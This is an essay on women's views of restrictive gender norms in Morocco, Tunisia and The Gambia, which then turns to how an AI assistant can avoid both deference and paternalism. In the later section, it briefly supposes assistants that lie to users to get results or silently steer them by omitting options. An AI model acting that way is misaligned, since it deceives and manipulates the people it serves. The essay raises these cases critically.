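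In 1999 the Moroccan government published a plan that would have raised the minimum age of marriage for girls from 15 to 18 and abolished polygamy. On 12 March 2000 the plan's supporters marched in Rabat and its opponents marched in Casablanca, with large numbers of women in both marches. Crowd estimates differ widely, but by most of them the Casablanca march was much larger. The difference in size is weak evidence of what Moroccan women in general thought of the plan, because turnout depends on how well organizers can mobilize and transport people, and the Islamist movements behind the Casablanca march had networks that no feminist association could match.

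The government shelved the plan. King Mohammed VI then appointed a commission that included three women. After Islamist suicide bombings in Casablanca in 2003 weakened the opposition, he put forward a new family code. Parliament passed it in early 2004, and the Islamist party whose supporters had marched in Casablanca voted for it. The code raised the age of marriage to 18, but judges could grant exceptions and did so freely. It ended a wife's legal duty to obey her husband and allowed polygamy only with a judge's permission.

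The code also kept the husband's duty to support his wife. A woman who had marched in Casablanca to protect her side of a patriarchal bargain therefore kept that support and no longer had a duty to obey her husband. Her marching showed that she opposed the plan as a whole, but not which parts of the old law she valued.

The debate has since shifted to inheritance, where a daughter generally receives half of a son's share. The proposals for further reform that Moroccan ministers presented in December 2024 included tighter limits on child marriage and polygamy but left the basic inheritance shares unchanged.

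Tunisia came closer to changing its inheritance rules. In 2018 a presidential committee led by Bochra Belhaj Hmida, a lawyer who had headed the country's best-known feminist association, recommended equal inheritance. Thousands demonstrated against the report in Tunis that August, and thousands marched in support two days later. In a poll by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy, 63 per cent of Tunisians and 52 per cent of Tunisian women opposed equal inheritance. President Beji Caid Essebsi backed a bill that made equal shares the default but let people opt out in their wills. Parliament never passed it, and his successor, Kais Saied, opposes the change.

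A majority of 52 per cent is slim, but women gave this answer against their own financial interest, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bargain. Many no doubt believe the Quran settles the matter. If the law required equal shares, such a woman could still follow her belief by giving part of her inheritance to her brother, but a woman who wants an equal share cannot claim one under the present law. The bill's weakness was that it let the parent, not the daughter, opt out, so a feminist with a traditional father would have gained nothing.

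### The Gambia bans cutting and nearly unbans it

Activists in Morocco and Tunisia asked for more than most people wanted and had to accept less. In The Gambia, activists won against public opinion and then had to defend their gains.

Yahya Jammeh, who ruled for 22 years after a coup, had the National Assembly ban cutting in 2015. Anyone who performed or requested it faced up to three years in prison, a fine of 50,000 dalasis (about $1,300 then), or both. If the girl died, the penalty was life imprisonment. Somji's interviewees suggest he acted under pressure from donors and local feminists. He lost power soon afterwards, and many Gambians assumed the law no longer applied.

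In January 2023 a GAMCOTRAP coordinator told the police about a cutting ceremony involving eight small girls. That August a court convicted the cutter and two mothers, and sentenced each to a fine of 15,000 dalasis (about $250) or a year in prison. A prominent imam, Abdoulie Fatty, paid the fines, and the Supreme Islamic Council issued a religious ruling in favour of cutting. A lawmaker, Almameh Gibba, then introduced a bill to repeal the ban. In March 2024 the National Assembly voted 42 to 4 to advance it. Only five of the Assembly's 58 members are women.

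The bill went to a committee for several months. Isatou Touray, who co-founded GAMCOTRAP and later served as the country's vice-president, writes in *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (2026) that her side campaigned during that time with radio programmes, billboards, calls to lawmakers and evidence on deaths and injuries. Nabaneh (2026) reports in *Women's activism in the context of religious counter-mobilisation* that more than 15 women who had undergone cutting testified. Others who had been ready to speak kept silent because of threats. About 30 members of the Assembly travelled to Cairo, where scholars at Al-Azhar University told them that Islam does not require cutting.

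The committee recommended keeping the ban, and on 15 July 2024 members voted 34 to 19 against repeal. Channels TV (2024) reported that members banged on the tables as they voted down one clause after another.

Touray credits the organisers. Somji agrees that they made a difference but also describes other pressures. Foreign governments and international organisations privately threatened to withdraw money and programmes, and perhaps to refuse visas to prominent supporters of cutting. The threat to withdraw money was serious because aid equalled about 12.5 per cent of national income in 2022. The committee's report also gave cover to members who disliked cutting but feared saying so. Somji interviewed only five people, from civil society, the media and international organisations, so it is unclear how much each pressure mattered.

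Gibba and his allies then asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban as a breach of religious and cultural freedom. The state argued that the court had no jurisdiction, according to Asemota's *Supreme Court adjourns for ruling on FGM case*, but the case went ahead. Hearings began in December 2025, according to AFP's *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Gambia's Supreme Court to Decide on FGM Ban* reports that a Muslim leader testified that cutting is useful because it reduces women's sexual desire. When asked about two babies who had died, he called their deaths God's will. One of them may have been Sarjo Conteh, a month-old girl who bled to death in August 2025.

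The state opened its defence in July 2026 with an Assembly official who explained how the 2015 law had passed, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026), and medical witnesses followed. The court was still considering the case on 30 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting* (2026).

### What Gambian women told interviewers

About 73 per cent of Gambian women aged 15 to 49 have undergone cutting. In the 2013 DHS, 65 per cent of women wanted the practice to continue. By 2020 that share had fallen to 46 per cent, and another 46 per cent wanted it to stop. Part of the fall may be due to women hiding their support, since Gambia banned cutting between the two surveys and the Ethiopian list experiments found that women under a ban did this.

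Afrobarometer, a network that runs opinion surveys across Africa, interviewed Gambians while the Assembly was considering the repeal bill. The percentages below come from its *Summary of results* (2024) and include both respondents who agreed and those who agreed strongly.

| Statement | Women who agree | Women who disagree | Men who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assembly should reject the bill to repeal the law on female circumcision | 43% | 47% | 45% |
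| Female circumcision should be prohibited whatever the religious or cultural justification | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Traditions should take precedence over laws against practices such as female circumcision and child marriage | 62% | 27% | 62% |
| Government should listen to religious leaders on the issue | 73% | 18% | 79% |
| Women should decide about their own bodies, including whether to undergo circumcision | 74% | 17% | 69% |
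| Women's voices should be heard in the debate | 84% | 10% | 81% |

The Assembly's vote thus went against the larger group of women, but the gap was only four points, small enough to be chance in a sample of about 600 women. The question was also easy to misread, because a woman who wanted to keep the ban had to agree with rejecting a bill to repeal it. On the plainer question about prohibition, a clear majority of women opposed a ban without exceptions. Counting only women's answers would not have changed the result on either question, so the second premise makes no difference here.

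The two figures add up to 136 per cent, so more than a third of the women must have agreed both that tradition should override such laws and that women should decide about their own bodies. Supporters of repeal can cite the 74 per cent who agreed that women should decide, and one of their groups calls itself Gambian Women Are Free To Choose. But most Gambian women who have undergone cutting were under five at the time. Taken literally, the principle that women should decide about their own bodies rules out cutting any girl too young to decide, which would end the practice in its present form.

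The two sides also mean different people when they speak of consent. Equality Now (2024), an international women's rights organisation, describes an early proposal to allow cutting for women who want it. Afrobarometer's *Gambians support women's autonomy on marriage but want restrictions on contraceptives* describes a change that would have allowed it with parental consent. *FGM and Consent in The Gambia* (2026), published in the Gambian newspaper The Point, objects that parents have no right to consent to harming a child. A woman who told Afrobarometer that women should decide may have been thinking of herself, a mother or an adult daughter, and we cannot determine which from the survey.

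Even clear support for repeal may rest on fear of what would happen to uncut women. In an article on the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, a Gambian woman in her fifties named Jarjou said she wanted the ban on cutting repealed because people call an uncut woman a *solima*, say that she smells bad and refuse to eat her food. "If we stop", she said, "women will suffer". Her answer counts towards the majority for cutting, but it is also a complaint about how her neighbours treat women.

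Some women who want to stop cutting may have little power to do so. The founder of Men For Equality, which runs more than 30 clubs for Gambian fathers who oppose the practice, told the Associated Press that he started the clubs after women said they could not make such decisions in their families.

### What feminist movements achieve

Mala Htun and S. Laurel Weldon's *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change* (2012) examines whether women's movements usually have this much influence. It compares 70 countries at ten-year intervals from 1975 to 2005, scoring each government from 0 to 10 on its measures against violence towards women, such as shelters, legal reforms and police training. It also records whether each country had a strong, autonomous feminist movement, meaning one independent of the state, political parties and other organisations with wider aims.

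Countries with strong autonomous women's movements had more measures against violence against women, even when Htun and Weldon allowed for national wealth, left-wing parties and the number of women in parliament. They argue that when women meet to discuss their own priorities, they identify problems that a party or a trade union would put off, as domestic violence long had been. International agreements mattered too, but largely because local activists used them to press their governments.

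Some of the link may not be the movements' doing, because governments that tolerate independent feminists may also be readier to act against violence. But Htun and Weldon followed countries over time, and it would be odd for a movement's independence to matter this much if governments were acting on their own initiative. In their later book, *The Logics of Gender Justice* (2018), they found that the pattern varies by subject. On what they call doctrinal questions, such as family law, where religious authorities claim jurisdiction, the tie between religion and the state matters more than feminist mobilisation. Nabaneh uses the same distinction to explain why female genital cutting is so contested in The Gambia, where opponents of the ban turned a question of children's health into one of religious duty.

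Htun and Weldon's finding is about influence. They did not test whether most women in the 70 countries wanted the measures, and a group may get the laws it wants without speaking for the public, as an arms manufacturers' association might. Their explanation does partly support the legitimacy of independent groups, because it suggests that these groups raise matters that women had no other way to raise. A survey could not have done this, since researchers decide in advance what to ask.

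### Who may speak for a group

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward argues that representation also happens outside elections. People constantly claim to stand for others, who can accept, reject or ignore the claim. Saward considers such a claim legitimate if the people it is about accept it and are free to refuse. By this test, GAMCOTRAP may speak for the Gambian women who accept it as their representative, but it may not say that Gambian women want the ban, because about half of them told Afrobarometer otherwise.

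The test is less reliable where refusing is dangerous. Women who spoke against cutting met hostility and public ridicule, according to The Point's *From the TRRC to the Supreme Court* (2026). If other women agree with these activists but are afraid to say so, the activists will appear to have fewer followers than they do. Support for the cutters may also be understated, because a woman who fears a prison sentence for her sister may keep quiet about her support.

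Jane Mansbridge's 1999 article *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* gives a different reason to listen to particular women. She argues that shared experience matters most where a group distrusts outsiders, or where a subject is so new to public debate that the group's interests are not yet settled. A man can vote for the right law but may not notice what is missing from it. The survivors who testified before the committee fit this argument because they had knowledge of infections and painful births that the male lawmakers lacked. Mansbridge also warns that choosing women to represent women encourages the belief that all women share one set of interests. A survivor's testimony shows what cutting did to her, and perhaps to many others, but it does not show that women who feel no such harm are deceived.

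Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) considers people who become informal representatives because an audience treats them as such. A journalist who asks one activist what "the women" think gives her that role, though no woman voted for her. The activist then has duties to the women she represents, including trying to find out whether they agree. But much of the responsibility lies with the audience, since a parliament, donor or technology company that consults only one organisation is choosing who speaks for the group.

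These theories should apply equally to women who organise for restriction. The plaintiffs before the Gambian Supreme Court include the Women's Association for Islamic Solidarity and Yassin Fatty, a cutter who was convicted in 2023 at the age of 95. Ten years earlier she had publicly given up cutting and taken money from GAMCOTRAP to start a bakery, but she then went back to cutting. She later told The New York Times that she would not stop even for a bag of money. Whatever one thinks of her, she knows the practice deeply, has long remembered what it means to the women around her, and has shown that she will make sacrifices for her view.

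Somji treats the women's groups on her side with more suspicion. Some have suggested that religious organisations paid for their transport and recruited girls from religious schools to protest. Many of their posters were in English, although more than half of Gambian women cannot read. Somji thinks this could point to manipulation. It could, but organisers everywhere hire buses, and anyone who wanted to reach foreign media would make posters in English. The groups defending the ban also had foreign money, so outside funding is not a reason to discredit only one side.

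A fair rule is to accept that each group speaks for the women who would agree that it does, and then look at whom its demands would bind. A demand that binds only the group's own members needs no majority, just as one woman's choice to veil needs none. The British League may have spoken, as it claimed, for women who did not want the vote, but its policy would also have denied the vote to women who had never accepted it as their voice. Gambian Women Are Free To Choose can speak for its members, but the people who would be cut are mostly infants, who cannot accept or reject a spokeswoman.

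This also counts against treating the ban's defenders as the girls' elected representatives, since no infant chose GAMCOTRAP either. GAMCOTRAP's case for protecting girls rests on evidence of harm and on the fact that an uncut girl can still decide for herself at twenty. According to Nabaneh, lawyers defending the ban likewise argued in court from informed consent, saying that parents' religious preferences cannot override the state's duty to protect children.

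The argument does not cover all of the 2015 law, which also forbids the operation to a grown woman who asks for it, as Ahmadu did in Sierra Leone. Defenders of the ban can make the good practical point that an exception for consenting adults would be easy to abuse in a country where families already cut newborns to escape detection. They can also argue that no woman whose neighbours would call her a *solima* is free to refuse, but that reasoning would let an activist discount almost any choice a woman makes in a conservative village, including joining the other side's march.

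## How an AI assistant can avoid both deference and paternalism

Surveys and women's organisations can inform a developer, but neither can settle what an assistant should tell a particular woman. Suppose that 60 per cent of women in a country agree that a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job, and a married woman there asks an assistant about work. Whether the assistant's answer is deferential, paternalistic or neither depends partly on how its developers use that figure.

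### A fact, a guess or a rule

The developers can treat the figure as a fact to report, as a guess about what a user wants, or as a rule to apply to her.

If the woman asks what people in her country think, the assistant should tell her, and add that 40 per cent of women did not agree. Hiding the figure because it might discourage her would be paternalism. The assistant should also give the wording of the question, because wording can change the result a great deal. It did when researchers in Bangladesh varied the wife's motive in questions about wife beating.

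As a guess, the figure is useful only until the user says something about herself. The following numbers are invented. Among 1,000 women, 600 accept the permission rule and 400 do not. In a given month, 5 per cent of those who accept it and 15 per cent of the others ask the assistant for help finding a job:

accept the rule and ask for help: 600 × 0.05 = 30
do not accept it and ask for help: 400 × 0.15 = 60

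Most women in the country accept the rule, but two-thirds of the women who ask for help do not. An assistant that assumes its users hold the majority view will therefore be wrong about the ones its answer affects most. Some of the remaining third may already have their husbands' permission.

The assistant applies the figure as a rule if it makes its help depend on the norm, for example by telling a woman to speak to her husband before it lists any vacancies. It is only guessing if it lists home-based work first, says why and changes the order on request, but if it leaves out jobs in other towns without telling her, it has applied a rule that she cannot see or reject. Tuning a model to a country's survey answers can easily have this effect, because it changes the model's recommendations without telling the user that they rest on a guess about her.

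### Fair principles in place of preferences

AI researchers have their own reasons for doubting that an assistant should simply satisfy people's preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) identifies three problems with revealed preferences, the preferences a system infers from behaviour. People want things that harm them, they want to control how others live, and they get used to deprivation and ask for too little. A system that followed such preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Behaviour is no better a guide than a survey here, because a wife who never applies for a job after her husband has refused permission behaves the same way as one who would rather stay at home.

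Gabriel also considers aligning AI with what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would exclude preferences based on mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or somebody else. Another option is to align AI with people's objective interests, such as health, education and a sense of self-worth. Gabriel sees a good deal of merit in this, but it does not settle whose interests should give way when they conflict. It would also let an assistant overrule a woman whenever it judged that a job would be good for her.

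He concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He discusses three ways to find them:

- identifying what different moral traditions already share, perhaps in the form of human rights
- asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society
- combining people's opinions through votes or public discussion

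Gabriel would let an assistant follow a society's own principles of justice, but he thinks developers may have to build in limits where a practice is oppressive or threatens human life, even if most people in that society support the practice.

An assistant built this way would probably not apply the rule that a wife needs her husband's permission to work, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes free choice of employment. People who did not know whether they would be husbands or wives, or devout or not, would also have good reason to reject an assistant that gave husbands the decision. Without the rule, a devout wife could still ask her husband, but under it a wife who wanted to decide for herself could not.

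The main objection is that people agree on human rights less than they seem to. Gabriel concedes that rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to education or health care give more guidance and have less support. He also notes that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so they may not apply to how a husband treats his wife. If 60 per cent of women accept the permission rule, they don't already agree on a principle that excludes it. A developer would have to claim that they would agree under fairer conditions, and critics could then ask, as they asked Nussbaum, who decides what those conditions are.

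### Asking what a good assistant does

Another approach is to ask what a good assistant would do, whatever its user's values are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They point out that current training already partly works this way, since raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they would want for their own lives.

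One proposal is that a good assistant does not presume to know a person's values, and does not apply what it learned in one situation to another without good reason. If a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help a user harm them.

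This standard distinguishes the wife who wants to live by the permission rule from the husband who wants to impose it on her. The assistant can help her because the choice concerns her own life, but her husband's request concerns her life, not his own. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences leads to the same result, but here the result follows from the assistant's job, so users need not accept Dworkin's theory of equality.

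It is hard to decide who should negotiate the standard. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that if the negotiators hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. For example, sixty percent of women might agree that a good assistant reminds wives to ask their husbands' permission. As partial protection, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most and perhaps, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect a wife who wants to work, but it would also let a devout woman veto any reply that treats permission as optional. Developers would still need a reason to count the first woman's objection and not the second's. The best reason is that a reply to somebody else leaves the devout woman free to ask her own husband.

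Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people who cannot agree can use different assistants, as long as each system imposes little on others. This works well for wives with different views of marriage, but less well for a couple who share one phone and one account.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI systems for competence, which means solving the user's real problem, within the non-negotiable limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, an assistant may adapt its language and manners to the user's culture. It may also adapt its advice on matters where reasonable people weigh values differently, such as family loyalty against independence. They warn that a system that faithfully reproduced every group's typical view of gender roles would give bias "a menu" rather than remove it.

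Kazeev and Phan's floor excludes deception better than it excludes restrictive norms. They describe how an assistant trained to produce good results, rather than to please, might learn that a lie sometimes works best. It could falsely tell a woman that an employer had already dismissed her husband's objections, or exaggerate her chances to keep her applying. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, which rules out the paternalistic letter from the Lahore case. The assistant may still choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, as an honest doctor does.

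The permission rule is harder for them. They say that each part of the floor has an external test, such as facts for accuracy and outcomes for competence, but that gender roles have none. By their criterion, a value counts as a legitimate difference if no external test shows that one side is right and if following either side is compatible with the floor. A rule that wives need permission to work seems to qualify, and an assistant could honestly, accurately and legally tell every wife to ask first.

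Kazeev and Phan say an AI system should not adopt acceptance of wife-beating as a value, but their minimum requirements, which include lawfulness and competence, do not clearly exclude it. Lawfulness excludes it where beating is illegal, but not in Mali, which has no law against it. Competence does not help much, because they define success by the user's goal, and a husband's goal may be his wife's obedience. They say separate safety limits on legal but harmful replies would remain, so the wife's protection would come from those limits. If so, the minimum requirements should include avoiding harm to other people, and the developer has to defend a view of harm after all.

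The law may even support a restrictive norm. If a country required wives to get their husbands' permission to work, an assistant trained to be lawful might hesitate to help a woman take a job without it. Kazeev and Phan do not want AI to obey every law blindly, but deciding which laws deserve obedience requires a judgment about justice, which none of their four goals supplies.

### Targets that move

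An assistant tuned to a country's current answers may keep repeating them after opinion has changed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to update the assistant without retraining the whole system. Developers build a small model of each participant's preferences. When a user asks a question, the assistant drafts several replies and a jury of these models votes on which one to send. Over time, developers recruit new participants for the jury.

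Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She set their typical values by hand, giving the earlier ones more respect for authority and less concern for equality. Each century's jury chose a different reply to a question about gender equality. A jury drawn from all three centuries usually chose the sixteenth-century jury's reply under two voting rules and the twentieth-century jury's reply under two others. These results depend on the values she assigned, so they are not evidence about history, but they show that the developer's choice of voting rule may determine the answer when a jury is divided.

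Freedman also calculates how far a jury's views can fall behind the population's. If developers recruit jurors each year and keep them for five years, the average juror's views are two years old. In countries with repeated surveys, women's acceptance of wife-beating has fallen by about 1.3 percentage points a year on average, so such a jury would overstate it by about 2.6 points, much less than a jury that was never updated.

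But the method follows opinion whichever way it moves. If support for the permission rule rose from 60 to 70 per cent after a religious campaign, the jury would shift too. Updating therefore keeps the target current, but it doesn't justify applying the majority's view to a woman who rejects it. The assistant might also influence the opinions that the developers then collect. If it had spent five years telling wives to ask permission, its advice could have produced some of the later support for the rule.

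Some researchers want to record people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a list of preferences cannot distinguish ambition from social pressure when both lead to the same choice. They want values described in a more structured way, which would help a system tell a change that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. One woman might say that asking her husband's permission is part of her faith, and another that he would throw her out if she didn't ask. A survey that asked only whether they accept the rule would count both as agreeing, but an assistant that knew their reasons could help each of them differently.

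Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also depends on people giving their own reasons. The woman who mentions her faith may be repeating what her husband told her to say, and an assistant has no reliable way to find out.

### One norm, three users

Three people in the imaginary country write to the assistant. A wife asks how to find a job. Another wife has a job offer and wants to live by the norm, so she asks for help getting her husband's permission. A husband asks how to stop his wife from taking a job. The assistant's developer could adopt any of three policies.

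| Request | Follow the majority | Correct the user | Inform and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wife wants to find a job | Tells her to get permission before applying | Helps her apply, and tells her not to ask her husband | Helps her apply, and asks about hours, travel and anything else she has to plan around |
| A wife wants to ask her husband's permission | Writes the request, and tells her to accept his decision | Criticises the norm, or writes a letter that announces her decision instead | Writes the request she wants, and asks what she would like to do if he refuses |
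| A husband wants to stop his wife from working | Writes to the employer to withdraw her application | Refuses, and lectures him | Declines to write to the employer, and offers to help him discuss his worries with her |

A policy of following the majority works fairly well for the wife who wants to ask permission, and a policy of correcting the user gives the job-seeker most of what she needs. A developer who tested either policy only on the kind of user it suits could easily conclude that it worked.

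Under the policy of informing and asking, the assistant should start helping the job-seeker at once. Asking first whether her husband agrees would imply that she needs his agreement. The assistant can instead ask what she has to plan around, as a careers adviser might ask anybody, and she can mention her husband if he matters. It should also tell her about practical obstacles, such as employers who demand a husband's signature, and let her decide how to deal with them.

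The assistant should give the wife who wants her husband's permission a sincere, well-written letter asking for it. Asking her what she would do if he refused may seem like a disguised attempt to change her mind. One test is whether a good adviser would ask the same question of someone whose values the adviser shared, and an adviser might well ask it of a Danish woman who wanted help persuading her husband to move abroad for her job. But the assistant should ask only once, and if the wife says she would accept his decision, it should write the letter and drop the subject.

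If a woman seems to think the law requires permission when it doesn't, the assistant should tell her. Her agreement with the norm may rest partly on that mistake, and if it doesn't, the information does her no harm. But a sincere commitment to obedience does not need correcting.

The husband may say that his wife agrees with him. The assistant cannot check this, but it does not need to, because if she does agree, she can withdraw the application herself. He is entitled to try to persuade her, so the assistant can help him write an honest letter about childcare or money. It should not help him threaten her, read her messages or contact her employer behind her back. If he fears what other men will say, the assistant can give him accurate figures about local opinion, as researchers did for husbands in Riyadh.

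Under this policy, the developer must accept that the same assistant will help one wife ask her husband's permission and help another do without it. Supporters of the norm will object that this treats permission as a choice, when they believe it is a duty. They are right that the policy is not neutral, since it gives the decision to the wife. The alternative gives it to husbands, including those whose wives object, and the developer has to choose between the two.

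### Khader's method in a chat window

Informing and asking partly resembles Khader's deliberative method, in which development workers and the women they serve decide together what to change. An assistant could ask a woman what she hopes a job would do for her and what stands in the way, suggest options, and leave the decision to her.

The development workers Khader describes can visit a household, see whether there is enough food, meet the mother-in-law and learn what happened to the last wife who complained. An assistant has only what the user types. A woman who asks for help finding work may not mention that her husband hits her or reads her phone. Advice to apply in secret could then put her in danger, and so could a saved conversation about leaving him. The assistant can reduce the risk by asking whether it is safe to discuss the subject on this device and by describing what might go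 wrong with each option. It still has much less information than a neighbour would, which is a reason to be cautious about urging her to defy her husband or to obey him.

Khader wants development agencies to change a woman's circumstances before they try to change anyone's mind. An agency can bring wages, child care or a workshop near the village, but an AI assistant can mostly only talk. The assistant comes closer to Khader's intention when it helps a user find a training grant, a legal clinic or an employer that hires women.

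Khader's conversations also take place within a community, where women hear one another's reasons and can act together. A user alone with an assistant cannot discover that her neighbour shares her doubts, and she cannot make alone the kind of collective pledge that Mackie thought was necessary to end footbinding. An assistant could tell her about any local groups instead of taking their place.

Finally, an assistant may talk to millions of people, while a development worker may influence a few dozen women. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably help form the preferences they serve. Even asking about a preference can change it, since people often work out what they want while answering. The paper cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed in their posts. This is evidence of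 influence on a large scale, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would change women's views about marriage.

Kanwal and Tran think developers should limit this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They want to rule out systems that increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and they want her to be able to look back on what happened and still approve of it. In the job-seeker's case, a developer could ask women like her, some months after they got the advice, whether they were glad of it.

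Asking women whether they approve in hindsight of how their views changed has the same weakness here as it did for the classes on gender equality, because people usually approve of their own conversions. A better test would compare women randomly assigned to different versions of the assistant. If women with the same starting views ended up with very different ones depending on the version, the assistant would be steering them, however satisfied they were. The developer should be equally worried about shifts towards the norm and shifts away from it.

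An assistant can limit steering by making its influence easy to see. It can give facts that the user can check, label its opinions as opinions if she asks for them, and raise a concern once instead of in every conversation. It will still have some influence, because even its choice of which facts to mention has an effect. But if the assistant states its reasons openly, a woman can argue with them, which she couldn't do if it silently left a job off a list of suggestions.

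### What the companies have published

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can understand and help to shape. In October it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that a model's instructions do not cover.

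OpenAI's new Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The Spec also rejects following instructions only literally. A model may mention consequences that the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the permission case, an assistant would make this mistake if it refused to write the wife's request because it predicted she would one day reject the norm.

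The answer on deference is less definite. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes following relevant social and professional norms. A supporter of the permission rule could say that it is a relevant social norm in the imaginary country. The job-seeker could reply that an assistant that applied it to her would weaken her ability to choose. Resolving this conflict between the two values requires deciding whether a norm is relevant because most people hold it or because the user accepts it. Treating a norm as information that the assistant should know and mention where it matters would satisfy both values.

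The Spec's order of authority raises another problem. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. A recruitment company might instruct its assistant to ask every married woman for her husband's consent. A woman using the assistant cannot simply override that instruction, so her protection depends on whether OpenAI's limits forbid it.

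Mowshowitz thinks the Spec's main weakness is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The permission rule would make a better example. A model would have to help a wife who wants to obey without imposing obedience on one who doesn't, and a reader could see how OpenAI ranks agency against local norms.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about matters within her own life and purview. This principle clearly supports helping the wife who wants to ask permission and counts against helping her husband withdraw her application. But supporters of the norm believe that a wife's job is within her husband's purview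 as well as her own. A developer who applies Anthropic's principle has to reject that belief, even where most women hold it.
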